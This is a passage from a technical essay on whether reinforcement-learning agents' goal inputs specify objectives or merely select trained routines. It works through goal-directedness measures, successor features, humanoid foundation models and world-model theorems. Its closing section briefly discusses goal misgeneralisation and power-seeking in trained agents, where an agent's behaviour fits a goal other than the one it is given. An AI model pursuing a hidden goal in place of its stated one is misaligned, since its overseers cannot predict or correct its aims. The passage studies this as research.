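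A goal input can pass the causal test without being an objective specification. A selector whose four routines all adapted to any change in the world would still end up on a corner when the goal was column 8, row 9. Kenton and colleagues' criterion can show that behaviour depends on its consequences for one goal, but the tester still has to vary the goal to find out whether the input specifies an objective.

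### How well does the stated goal predict behaviour?

The second measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, which MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. It scores a policy by how much better one can predict its actions by assuming that it pursues a given objective than by assuming that it acts at random. Since an agent may pursue an objective badly, the calculation considers a whole range of competence. It uses predicted policies π_β that favour actions with higher expected reward, more strongly as the number β grows, and are otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice among n actions,

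MEG = max_β E[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)],

where E is the average over what the agent actually does.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is to the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also puts 80% on the cheese's side. With natural logarithms, its average score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, and a coin-flip prediction scores log ½ = −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. A mouse that always flees the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, and always fleeing is as unlikely to be one as always approaching.

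MacDermott and colleagues say that, for an agent with a goal input, the objective has to depend on the instruction. Suppose the mouse receives the instruction "left" or "right" equally often and obeys it 80% of the time. It then ends on each side half the time, so an objective that concerns only the final square can't predict its choices, and MEG is 0. If the objective is to match the final square to the instruction, MEG is 0.19 again.

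The grid agents' scores depend heavily on the choice of goals and objectives. In a simplified calculation, each attempt is one choice among 100 stopping cells, and the objective is to stop on the goal. Over all 100 goals, the specification scores 6.6 bits, the nearest-corner selector about 0.04 and the inert input 0. With only the four trained corners as goals, the selector also scores 6.6 bits.

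If the analyst lets the method search for whichever objective fits best, it can choose "stop on the corner nearest to the goal". That objective predicts the selector perfectly, and the selector also scores 6.6 over all 100 goals. MacDermott and colleagues similarly warn that any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions if the set of possible objectives is rich enough. To tell a selector from a specification, the analyst must therefore fix the objective in advance as the one the goal input is meant to express.

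In one of their experiments, set in a small grid with a cliff and gusts of wind, they measured policies that were optimal for goal areas of different sizes. The score for the true objective was 37.8 for a goal area of one square, 16.8 for three squares and 18.9 for four. More policies do well when the target is large, so doing well is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing it. The best test goals are therefore ones that an agent would seldom reach by accident.

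### What finite testing can't establish

Tests can more easily refute the claim that a goal input is a specification than confirm it. If an agent given certain goals repeatedly and competently completes the wrong trained task, its goal input is not a specification for any range that includes those goals. Passes can rule out small selectors. For example, an agent that reliably stops on 40 different cells from the same start must have at least 40 routines if each routine ends in one place. But passes never rule out a larger selector that happens to cover every goal tested.

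The range is usually too large to test completely. For each goal on the 10-by-10 grid, there are about 14 trillion ways to place ten blocked cells. If an agent passes 300 tests drawn at random from the stated range, a tester can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of the range. That may still leave billions of failures, and they may cluster in the situations that matter most. The estimate also doesn't cover situations outside the range. For example, tests on grids without red cells won't reveal that an agent avoids red cells whatever its goal.

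MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the same limits in their measure. It describes how well an objective predicts behaviour in the situations the agent encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move leads them into different situations. A low score may mean only that the tester left out a variable that the agent's goal depends on. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining the algorithm inside a network could one day give answers that hold up better when conditions change, but they considered such methods to be at an early stage and behavioural tests more practical for now.

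## Cases between a selector and a specification

Some agents fall between the corner selector and the agent that can reach any cell. They have learned only a few behaviours but still respond sensibly to goals they were never given in training, because they use the goal's content for more than looking up a number.

### Evaluating a stored library

A row of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, has food in cell 0 and water in cell 5. An agent starts in cell 3, can move left, move right or stay, and collects an item by entering its cell. In training it learned one policy for getting the food and one for getting the water. Under each policy, the agent goes straight to the item and stays there. A selector with these two policies would collect only one item even if its goal were to get both.

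Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, found a better use for such a library. They describe each step by a few numbers, the features φ. Here there are two features. The first is 1 when the agent collects food, the second is 1 when it collects water, and each is 0 otherwise. A goal is a list of weights w, one per feature, and the reward for a step is φ·w, the sum of each feature times its weight. Getting the food is w = (1, 0), and getting the water is w = (0, 1).

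Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following a given policy π afterwards, with later rewards discounted by γ. Then

Q(s, a) = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …]

= E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w

= ψ(s, a)·w.

The weights are the same at every step, so they can be factored out of the sum. The remaining factor, ψ, is the expected discounted total of each feature under π. Barreto and colleagues call these numbers the successor features. They depend on the policy and the world but not on the goal, so an agent that has learned ψ for a stored policy can compute that policy's value for any new w with one multiplication. The food policy reaches the food on its third step, so with γ = 0.9 its ψ at the start is (0.81, 0). The water policy reaches the water on its second step, so its ψ is (0, 0.9).

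The agent then acts by a rule they call generalised policy improvement:

π(s) = argmax_a max_i ψ_i(s, a)·w,

where i runs over the stored policies. At every step, the agent evaluates each action followed by each stored policy, and takes the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues prove that this does at least as well as every policy in the library if the stored values are exact. If the values may be off by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ).

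Suppose the new goal is to get both items, w = (1, 1). The water policy is worth 0.9 and the food policy 0.81, so the agent goes for the water. After that, only the food policy is worth anything, so the agent fetches the food too. It collects 0.9 + 0.9⁶ = 1.43, more than either stored policy would. If the goal is to avoid both items, w = (−1, −1), the agent steps into cell 4 and stays there permanently. Either stored policy would eventually collect an item, and staying in cell 4 delays that penalty as long as possible. Neither stored policy ever stands still while both items remain, so this behaviour is not in the agent's library.

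The rule can also make the agent fetch the wrong item first. With w = (1.2, 1), the food policy is worth 0.97 and the water policy still 0.9, so the agent fetches the food first and collects 1.45 in total. Fetching the water first would have brought 1.54. This happens because the rule values each stored policy as if the agent would follow it for ever, which leaves out the second item. From this starting cell, the agent never loses more than about 8% of the best possible total when both weights are positive. With two stored policies, it therefore satisfies the inequality for a specification, with δ = 0.08, for infinitely many goals.

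Barreto and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss in general. If the agent has stored an optimal policy for each of several trained goals w_j, the rule's loss on a new goal w is at most

2/(1 − γ) · (φ_max · min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε),

where φ_max is the length of the largest feature vector, 1 in the example. The loss can grow with the distance from w to the nearest trained goal, which makes precise the idea that an agent should do well on goals like those it has practised. The numbers can be very loose, though. The trained goal nearest to (1.2, 1) is (1, 0), at a distance of 1.02, so the limit is 20 × 1.02 = 20.4, in a world where no agent can collect more than 1.54. The guarantee starts to mean something only very near a trained goal. For w = (1, 0.01) it limits the loss to 0.2, against a best total of about 0.81. The distance also depends on scale. Multiplying (1, 0) by ten leaves the best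 behaviour unchanged, but it raises the limit from 0 to 180.

The method does much better in practice than this guarantee suggests. In one experiment, a simulated two-joint arm had 12 possible targets but trained on only four. Practice on one target also improved the arm's performance on the others, including the eight for which it had no policy. Its goal input was a list of 12 switches with one on. That is the usual format for choosing from a list, so the format of a goal input doesn't show whether it is a selector or a specification. The researchers helped the agent, however, by using as features its distances to all 12 targets, including the eight it never trained on.

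The features determine what a goal can express. In the row of cells, no w can tell the agent to stop in cell 1, because neither feature represents that cell. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) proves that some guarantee holds even for goals that no combination of the features expresses exactly. Changes to the world are a bigger problem. Barreto and colleagues assume that only the rewards change, and ψ incorporates the effects of every move. If someone blocks cell 2, the stored values still predict food on the third step until the agent relearns them. Such an agent would pass many tests with novel goals but could still get stuck at a blocked corridor.

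### One family of policies for every reward

A continuous family of policies can replace the stored library. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced forward-backward representations, which give each policy π_z a code z, a list of d numbers. The agent first explores without any reward and learns two functions, F and B, whose outputs are also lists of d numbers. The dot product of F(s, a, z) and B(s′, a′) estimates how much time the agent will spend doing a′ in s′ if it takes a in s now and follows π_z from then on. Later time counts for less, and the estimate is relative to how often the pair (s′, a′) appears in the training data.

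Once someone supplies a reward r, a single average turns it into the policy's input:

z_r = E[r(s, a) · B(s, a)].

The average is over situations from the training data. An action's value is the time spent in each situation multiplied by the reward there, summed over all situations, which equals F(s, a, z)·z_r. The policy picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z, so when z = z_r it picks the best action according to its own value function. A policy that does this everywhere is optimal. Touati and Ollivier prove that, if F and B are exact, this gives the best policy for any bounded reward without planning.

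Setting z to the value of B at a particular place sends the agent there. Subtracting a multiple of B for forbidden places makes the agent avoid them while still reaching the target, and adding the values of B for two targets sends it to the nearer one. Touati and Ollivier point out that an agent trained only to reach single goals can't take on such tasks afterwards. They illustrated these combined rewards with sample paths but did not measure success rates.

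Compressing a reward into d numbers loses information. Suppose d = 2 and the data consist of four places, where B is (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A reward of 1 at the first place gives z = (0.25, 0). A reward of 1 at both the first and third places gives (0, 0), the same code as no reward at all, and every action then scores the same. A real system with more dimensions loses less, but Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that any reward uncorrelated with B counts as zero. They expected small d to blur the fine detail of a reward while keeping its broad shape. In a small maze with d = 25, the agent often stopped right next to its goal. The clumsy agent fails in the same way, with misses that cluster around the stated goal.

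How large d must be depends on the range of goals. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. The 10-by-10 grid with four moves would need 400, and a world with continuous positions would need infinitely many. By contrast, Touati and Ollivier argue that four dimensions are enough for navigation on a two-dimensional grid. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is therefore correct that the method can in theory represent any reward, but systems of this kind come close to the best policy only for rewards that their learned features can express, as Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) note in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*.

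Zheng and colleagues also prove that, with fewer dimensions, the estimated values are wrong by arbitrarily large amounts for some rewards, though this doesn't show how common such rewards are. They question whether training settles on the right answer, since F and the policies depend on each other. A simpler version, which learns about one fixed policy and improves on it once, scored 24% higher on average on new rewards across ten test domains, so part of the shortfall in practice probably comes from training difficulties.

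Some goals aren't sums of rewards. Visiting every room equally often, for example, depends on the whole pattern of visits, so no reward for being in a particular room captures it. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) describes existing forward-backward methods as restricted to sums of rewards and proposes an extension that handles goals like this one.

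### Humanoids that take a reward as a prompt

The largest tests of this approach use behavioural foundation models, which are policies trained without a particular task and then prompted with a reward, a pose or a recorded motion. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, report that plain forward-backward training tends to collapse to a few policies when d is limited and the data cover the world poorly. The agent then behaves much like a selector, although the family of codes is still infinite. To prevent this, they also trained the policies to imitate human movement in about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings.

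The resulting model, Meta Motivo, was tested on 45 rewards for a simulated humanoid. It scored on average 61% of what a policy trained separately for each reward achieved, and a larger version scored 72%. Fifty human judges who watched clips found that the smaller model solved about as many of the reward tasks as the separately trained policies, and rated its movements more human-like in 83% of cases. Part of the gap in score therefore reflects style. The training for human-like movement acts as a standing objective, held in the weights, that applies whatever the goal input contains and can't be seen from the reward alone.

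Meta Motivo struggles with rewards that call for movement unlike the recordings it was trained on, especially movement on the ground. It also can't do tasks that involve navigating or handling objects, because its input covers only its own body. For example, it couldn't use a reward for standing next to a chair.

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) put a related model on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The robot followed rewards for walking speed, wrist height and crouching, and adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms raised. When given a target pose it could not physically reach, it settled into a natural pose close to the target. The impossible-goal test predicts this result for a specification with a graded objective.

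In simulation, Li and colleagues compared the deployable model with an idealised version that had full information and unchanging physics. The deployable model was 2.5% worse at following motions, 10.7% worse at reaching poses and 25.9% worse at optimising rewards. They attribute the drop on rewards partly to rewards that are given only in a narrow set of states, so that small errors can greatly reduce the score. They also suspect the step that computes the code z, which uses a random sample of recorded states. The same reward can therefore produce different codes, and for one of the rewards they examined, a few of these codes led to very poor results.

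In *P-BFM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the ground under the robot. They computed z without terrain information and gave the policy a depth camera, so one code could produce a different step height, stride and foothold on each surface. This improves on a library with fixed dynamics because the goal stays the same while the means change. With the code alone, however, robots drifted off their heading or stepped in place in front of obstacles, keeping the right style of movement but making no progress. The researchers fixed this by adding explicit inputs for direction and speed, which suggests that the part of the code meant to control the robot's travel had little effect.

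### Planning towards a goal image

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) controls a robot arm using a picture of the finished state as its goal input. The system converts the current camera view and the goal picture into lists of numbers, proposes many sequences of arm movements, and uses a learned model to predict the list that each sequence would produce. It makes the first movement of the sequence whose predicted list is closest to the goal picture's, then takes a new camera view and repeats the search. Because it searches for movements this way, it doesn't need an existing policy for that particular picture.

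In what the AI researcher Beren Millidge calls direct optimisation, the agent searches for the best action at the moment of choice, a* = argmax_a J(a; s, g), where J scores how well an action serves the goal g in state s. In amortised optimisation, training fits a function f beforehand, and at the moment of choice the agent just computes a = f(s, g). It is called amortised because the computation done in training is spread over all the later uses.

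On the 10-by-10 grid, a direct optimiser that starts in column 5, row 5 and whose goal is the top-right corner could try all 4¹⁰ sequences of ten moves, about a million, and find the 252 that end there. If someone blocked a cell and the optimiser's model included the block, the optimiser would discard the sequences that pass through that cell. An amortised policy computes each move in one pass through a network, and whether it gets round the block depends on what it learned in training.

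Millidge argues that a direct optimiser, given enough computing time, can find a plan unlike anything it has done before, so its objective matters most for predicting its behaviour. He expects an amortised agent to stay closer to what it has done before because it generalises from its training, so its training data matter as much as its reward.

The distinction between selectors and specifications is different from the one between amortised and direct optimisation. Wu and colleagues' house-navigation planner searched directly, but it could only choose among eight fixed networks. An amortised policy that has learned to reach all 100 cells on any grid meets the definition of a specification over that range without searching.

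Most capable systems also combine learned behaviour with search. Barreto and colleagues' agent learns ψ in advance, then does a small search over actions and policies at each step. The Go program AlphaGo uses trained networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and a search to choose a move. People also combine habits with planning, and Millidge himself expects advanced AI to be a mixture. Some critics doubt that a network's design can show that it does no search, since nobody knows what a single pass through a large network can compute.

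The humanoid experiments show why engineers mix the two. Tirinzoni and colleagues tried a planner with access to the true simulator. It earned 17.8% more reward than Meta Motivo but took at least 30 minutes to produce ten seconds of movement, while Meta Motivo took about 12 seconds, including the time to work out z. The planner still scored well below the policies trained separately for each reward, and planners that relied on a learned model did poorly on every task. Searching at the moment of choice doesn't make a goal input work better as a specification if the search is too shallow or the model is wrong.

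With an extra 4 kg on its torso, Li and colleagues' robot lost its balance within 5 seconds when given the code for a one-legged pose. They kept the network's weights fixed and searched in simulation for a better code, z, and the robot then balanced for more than 15 seconds. This combined an amortised policy with direct optimisation of its goal input. The new code no longer simply described the pose, so reading it as a description would be slightly misleading.

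V-JEPA 2's goal pictures have limits too. The planner minimises a distance between lists of numbers, and that distance may depend as much on the arm's position as on the cup's. To move an object from one place to another, V-JEPA 2's developers supplied intermediate pictures, such as one of the object in the gripper, so people did part of the planning.

### A table with every answer

An extreme case of amortised optimisation is a table that lists the best action for every situation and every goal. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a similar machine, which stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a limited length and looks up what to say next. It could pass for an intelligent person, but Block thought it obvious that the machine had no intelligence of its own. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour.

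A table for the grid covering every position, goal and placement of ten blocked cells would have about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ entries. Each entry needs two bits to record one of four moves, so the table would take up about 35 million gigabytes. If someone built it without mistakes, would its goal input specify an objective or select among an enormous number of stored behaviours?

Under the definitions above, the table is a specification. The inequality that defines a specification depends only on the probability of achieving each goal, and the table achieves every reachable goal as often as any agent could. It isn't a selector, because a selector must have fewer routines than goals. It would pass every test in the stated range, including those with blocked corridors. Knowing the objective lets someone predict where the agent will be in twenty steps equally well whether the agent searches or looks up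 its actions, because whoever filled in the table must have worked out the best action for each goal.

There is a reasonable case that the table's goal input is not a specification. A specification is supposed to be something the agent steers towards, and the table never uses the goal's content. Any other code could replace the goal cell's coordinates, as long as each code still led to the right entries. A planner's objective also carries over to situations nobody prepared for. On an 11-by-11 grid, or one where moves sometimes fail, the table has no entries, while a planner with a correct model of the new grid still finds a route. An observer who knows the mechanism can therefore predict this difference, which no test within the table's range can show.

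Whether the distinction concerns behaviour or mechanism affects predictions only outside the tested range or when the agent is imperfect. If it concerns behaviour, an observer who knows the goal can predict the agent only within the stated range. If it concerns mechanism, finding that the agent searches over an accurate model would justify relying on the goal in unfamiliar situations too, at least as far as the model stays accurate. A wrong entry in a table affects one situation and gives no evidence about the others. A planner whose model wrongly marks a cell as blocked will avoid that cell on every route, so a few observed mistakes would predict many more.

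The behavioural definition seems better to keep, because people can check it. The mechanism is then evidence of how far the behaviour will extend, and a network's size alone provides some of this evidence. The smaller version of Meta Motivo has 25 million weights, or about 0.1 gigabytes at four bytes each. If a network of that size reliably found its way around randomly blocked grids, it could not be storing the full table, as Block's machine does. It would have to compute its moves from something far more compact, perhaps a map it searches or a set of good rules for getting round obstacles.

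## What flexible goal pursuit requires inside the agent

A small network that finds its way around any blocked grid can't be storing every answer, but its size doesn't show what it stores instead. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, meaning information that predicts how its actions change the environment. The proof holds for any network design and training method because it relies only on how the agent acts when given different goals.

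### The environment and the goals

*General agents contain world models*, in the version with Alexis Bellot as a fourth author, assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′ depends only on s, a and s′, and never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes worlds where something can break permanently. It also sees the whole state and chooses actions without randomness. A grid where moves sometimes fail and leave the agent in place meets these conditions. In this setting, a world model is an estimate of P for every combination of s, a and s′, with a known limit on the error.

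A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to meet in a fixed order, or a choice between several such sequences. Each sub-goal is a condition on the current step, the next step or some later step. For example, a maintenance robot may have the goal of either completing the steps of a repair in order or finding an engineer and raising the alarm. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

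The failure rate δ is the shortfall allowed by the inequality that defines a specification. The theorem applies to agents that satisfy this inequality for every goal up to depth n.

### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose a move right from column 5, row 5 works with probability p. A tester wants to find p but can only give the agent goals and watch its first move. The tester sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. Either it moves up first, then tries the move right ten times and at most k attempts work, or it moves down first, then tries the move right ten times and more than k attempts work.

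The agent has to commit with its first move. The goal has no deadline, so the agent can return to the cell for as many attempts as it needs, and its chance of success depends only on how often the move works. If p = 0.7, the chance that at most six of ten attempts work is 0.35, and the chance that at most seven work is 0.62. The best agent therefore moves down when k = 6 and up when k = 7. An agent with δ = 0.1 has to do the same, because the opposite choice would succeed with probability 0.35 when k = 6 and 0.38 when k = 7, far below 90% of the best agent's 0.65 and 0.62.

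The tester raises k from 0 to 10, sees the agent switch at 7 and estimates p as 7/10. The switch generally comes near the median number of successes, which is close to p times the number of attempts. A perfect agent would have switched at 7 for any p between about 0.65 and 0.74, so a more precise estimate takes more attempts. The tester can build a complete model by repeating the procedure for every cell, move and outcome.

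This goal has depth 21, one for the first move and two for each attempt. *General agents contain world models* gives a limit on the error for any depth n above 1:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where P̂ is the tester's estimate. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.24 at n = 11, which allows five attempts, and about 0.07 at n = 101, which allows fifty. Even a poor agent has to know a lot if it can handle long goals. With δ = 0.9, it may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, yet the limit still falls to 0.07 at n = 901.

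If a move always works or never works, P(1 − P) is 0 and the estimate is exact. An agent that chose an impossible branch would have no chance of success, which breaks the standard for any δ below 1. On a grid where moves never slip, the agent's choices therefore reveal every wall. For rare events, however, the error limit can exceed the probability being estimated. If a door jams once in a thousand attempts, the limit at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, five times the probability of a jam, so an agent can meet the standard without knowing that the door ever jams.

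The goals in this proof are unwieldy because their two branches together cover every possible order of success and failure, which means 1,024 orders for ten attempts and about 10¹⁵ for fifty. Cifuentes proved that goals with just two sequences are enough, such as "the move works once" or "the move fails s times in a row". If a perfect agent prefers three failures to one success, but one success to four failures, then p, the probability that the move works, must lie between the solutions of p = (1 − p)⁴ and p = (1 − p)³, which are about 0.28 and 0.32. With these goals, the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n in the original formula.

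Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that randomise, as long as δ is below ½. An agent that tossed a coin between the branches would get at least half the best possible chance of success without knowing anything about p.

### Why depth matters

An agent that cares only about the next step needs no such model. Suppose one button lights a lamp with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8. The best agent presses the first button, but it would also do so if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. Theorem 2 of *General agents contain world models* shows that even if an agent chooses perfectly for every goal that concerns only the next state, its choices don't narrow the possible range of any single transition probability. The proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the choices carry no information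 about them.

Longer goals let the tester weigh one success of a move against several failures, and so measure the probability of success itself. The agent may know more than its choices reveal. The theorem shows only that it doesn't need this extra knowledge to be competent at immediate goals.

### Recovering a model in practice

*General agents contain world models* also describes an experiment in a randomly generated world with 20 states, 5 actions and at most five possible outcomes per action. Each agent learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. The agents estimated the transition probabilities from this experience and planned with them. The extraction procedure had no access to those estimates and used only the agents' responses to two-branch goals. The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities for some of the settings.

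| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals hardly helped with the least experienced agents, probably because those agents' estimates were poor. Over 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times on average. With 100 attempts, an estimate of a probability of 0.2 is typically off by about 0.03. The procedure therefore seems to have recovered roughly as much as the agents could have known.

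All the agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Even so, as the agents became able to handle deeper goals with an average shortfall of 4% or less, the average error fell at about the rate the theorem gives. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a related result for average performance on families of tasks that involve predicting the outcomes of actions.

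The experiment shows that the extraction works, but it can't show that agents built without a model acquire one, since all of these agents were built with one.

### Selectors and world models

A selector with only a few routines can't meet the standard for every goal of even moderate depth. A goal of depth four can prescribe the next four cells the agent enters. From column 5, row 5 on the open grid, there are 4⁴ = 256 such paths. A routine that doesn't receive the goal and never randomises follows only one of them, so a selector would need at least 256 such routines, and the number grows steeply with depth. A selector with four corner routines fails nearly all of these goals, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, however reliably it reaches the corners.

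However, the goals that reveal the model don't rule out selectors by themselves. Cifuentes observes that because these goals have no deadline, an agent can achieve them as well as any policy could by moving at random after its first move. Two routines would be enough, one that first moves up and one that first moves down, with both wandering for ever afterwards. The map c, which assigns a routine to each goal, would have to contain all the knowledge about the world. A tester could recover an accurate world model from this agent, even though the agent could hardly pursue anything.

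A model can also sit unused behind a narrow goal input. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, study agents that learn Q(s, a, g), the value of action a in state s for goal g. If the agent's values are right, they satisfy

Q(s, a, g) = E[r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)],

where r is the reward in the next state s′, V is the value of being there, and the average is over the states that the action may lead to. Training usually adjusts Q until it fits the environment. Letcher and colleagues instead keep a trained agent's Q fixed and adjust a model of the environment until it fits Q. They call this P-learning.

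A single goal may not be enough to determine the model. If the only goal is the top-right corner of the open grid, the cells in column 9, row 10 and column 10, row 9 are both one step away and have the same value, so Q doesn't show which of them a move leads to. Adding the bottom-right corner as a goal distinguishes them, because it is 10 steps from the first and 8 from the second. The distances to these two corners are enough to identify every cell. An agent trained only on the corners would therefore contain a complete map of the grid if its values were exact, but it might still be unable to stop in column 3, row 7 when that was its goal.

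Letcher and colleagues prove that one goal is enough in a finite world without chance if that goal gives every state a different value. For worlds with chance, their guarantee requires at least as many goals as states, though agents in their experiments often needed fewer. In three versions of a small four-room maze, 1 goal was enough for near-perfect recovery when moves were reliable, 4 when there was wind and 20 when the agent was sometimes teleported.

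Their result with Reacher, a simulated robot arm, is the most relevant to goal inputs. They trained an agent on four goals, all about the arm's position, and extracted its model. They then trained new policies entirely inside that model to reach particular angular velocities, and these performed close to optimally. The original agent had knowledge useful for such goals, but its training had never connected that knowledge to its goal input.

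Unlike the agents in the earlier experiment, these had no explicit model, so the results are better evidence that ordinary training can produce a model. But the method needs access to the agent's values, which a policy that only imitates demonstrations may not have.

An agent therefore needs a world model for its goal input to specify objectives over a wide range of deep goals. But finding a world model inside an agent doesn't show that its goal input specifies an objective, because the model may not be connected to the part of the network that processes the goal.

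### Containing a model and using it

*General agents contain world models* proves that the policy encodes a world model. The researchers state that this doesn't show how the agent uses the model, for example whether it plans with it. If the giant table of stored answers covered goals of this kind, a tester could recover the transition probabilities from its answers, even though the table never predicts anything. The theorem holds for both direct and amortised optimisation, and it doesn't establish whether the agent also has standing objectives.

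It is still stronger than the similar "good regulator theorem" that Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970, according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *General agents contain world models* objects that their theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator doesn't randomise. Such a regulator could respond identically to every state and still count as a model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that an agent which regulates its environment well can be interpreted as having a model of it, but not that it must be, and the model doesn't have to match the true environment. By contrast, the procedure of Richens and colleagues recovers the real transition probabilities, with a limit on the error.

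### Hidden states and changing worlds

The original theorem requires the agent to see the whole state, which real robots rarely do. Cifuentes proved that it also holds when the agent sees only partial observations. Oddly, the result covers even a world where every state looks the same. The goals in the proof need no skilled movement, so the agent only has to know at its first move which branch is more likely to succeed. This relies on the goals referring to the true states. If they referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent in that world could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if speed mattered, since wandering would no longer be good enough.

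Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, approach partly observable environments differently, by assuming that the environment can be reset. A tester can then recreate the same history, probe the agent repeatedly, and recover a model of how observations follow one another. Accepting approximate matches to an earlier situation adds only a small error and greatly reduces the probing needed.

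Changing environments leave a bigger gap, because a specification has to work across environments as well as goals. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. *General agents contain world models* argues that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. For instance, an agent may predict that a lamp and an alarm come on together without knowing which one triggers the other. That is enough to plan for any goal in the building as it stands, but not to predict whether the alarm will still come on after someone disconnects the lamp.

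In both of these theorems, an input identifies the agent's current task or environment. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) remove the environment label, so the agent has to work out from its own experience which environment it is in. They prove that if two environments call for different actions in the same state, an agent that is nearly optimal in both must have different memories in each when it reaches that state. Suppose the agent is certain to reach that state, discounting is negligible and a wrong action there lowers its total value by 1. If its total is within 0.1 of the best possible in each environment, the two distributions of memory contents must differ by at least about 0.8, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap.

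The agent on the grid where left and right may be swapped must remember whether the swap has happened, which takes only one bit. Yamin and colleagues show that this bit doesn't by itself contain the transition probabilities. A decoder can recover those only if the agent's memory also supports good predictions of value for a further set of goals that each test a single step. An agent that remembers the swap could steer correctly with or without it and still have no record of how often its moves slip.

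## Does reading the goal input reveal what the agent will optimise?

An observer who finds "column 3, row 7" in an agent's goal input would like to conclude that the agent will try to reach that cell. Knowing that the agent contains a good world model isn't enough, because the model may serve some other aim. The conclusion follows only if four premises hold:

1. Influence: the goal input affects what the agent does.
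2. Content: the agent steers towards what the goal input describes, for novel goals as well as trained ones.
3. No rival: no standing objective in the weights competes with the stated goal.
4. Stability: the agent doesn't later reinterpret the stated goal or replace it.

The conclusion is about what the agent aims at, and an agent can aim at a cell without reaching it. The influence premise is the easiest to check because it is false only if the input has no effect on the agent.

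### When the input only names a routine

A selector satisfies the influence premise but not the content premise. An observer who watches the nearest-corner agent on its four trained goals sees it reach the stated cell every time, and so learns to trust the goal input. But when the input changes to column 3, row 7, the agent walks to column 1, row 10, five steps from the stated cell. Over all 100 possible goals, an observer who trusts the input would predict the destination correctly for the four corners and wrongly for the other 96.

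The input contributes only a number from 1 to 4, and the weights determine what each routine does. Even for a trained goal, the label doesn't show what its routine tends towards. On the 10-by-10 grid, "go to column 10, row 10" and "go right and up until you hit the walls" can produce the same moves. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) calls the set of such candidate goals the training-compatible goal set. It contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward in every situation visited during training. For the CoinRun agent, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level.

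If training covers only the four corners, any assignment of destinations to the other 96 goals fits the training record. With 100 possible destinations for each goal, there are 100⁹⁶, or 10¹⁹², assignments, and only one of them sends every goal to its own cell. These assignments aren't equally likely, since training favours some patterns over others and "go to the stated cell" is a simple pattern. But we can't tell from the training record alone whether the agent has learned it.

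A routine can also lead reliably to one place without containing anything recognisable as a goal. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* requires only that the agent could achieve the intended goal and that its behaviour fits some other goal instead. The agent need not represent that other goal internally or want to pursue it.

Editing the goal input can't give a selector a new aim. An operator who enters column 3, row 7 changes which of the four routines runs, but no entry produces a fifth. Adding one requires changing the weights, for instance by further training. Edits inside a network can have the same limitation. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an agent in a cross-shaped maze with a different object in each arm. Adding one constant to all the numbers that a layer of the network passed on redirected the agent to a different object, with much more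 precise control than many other edits. However, this only chose among objects that the agent had already learned to pursue. *Searching for Goals* reports small sets of weights tied to particular goals in a game-playing agent, but found no common set that could serve an arbitrary goal.

### What a specification leaves open

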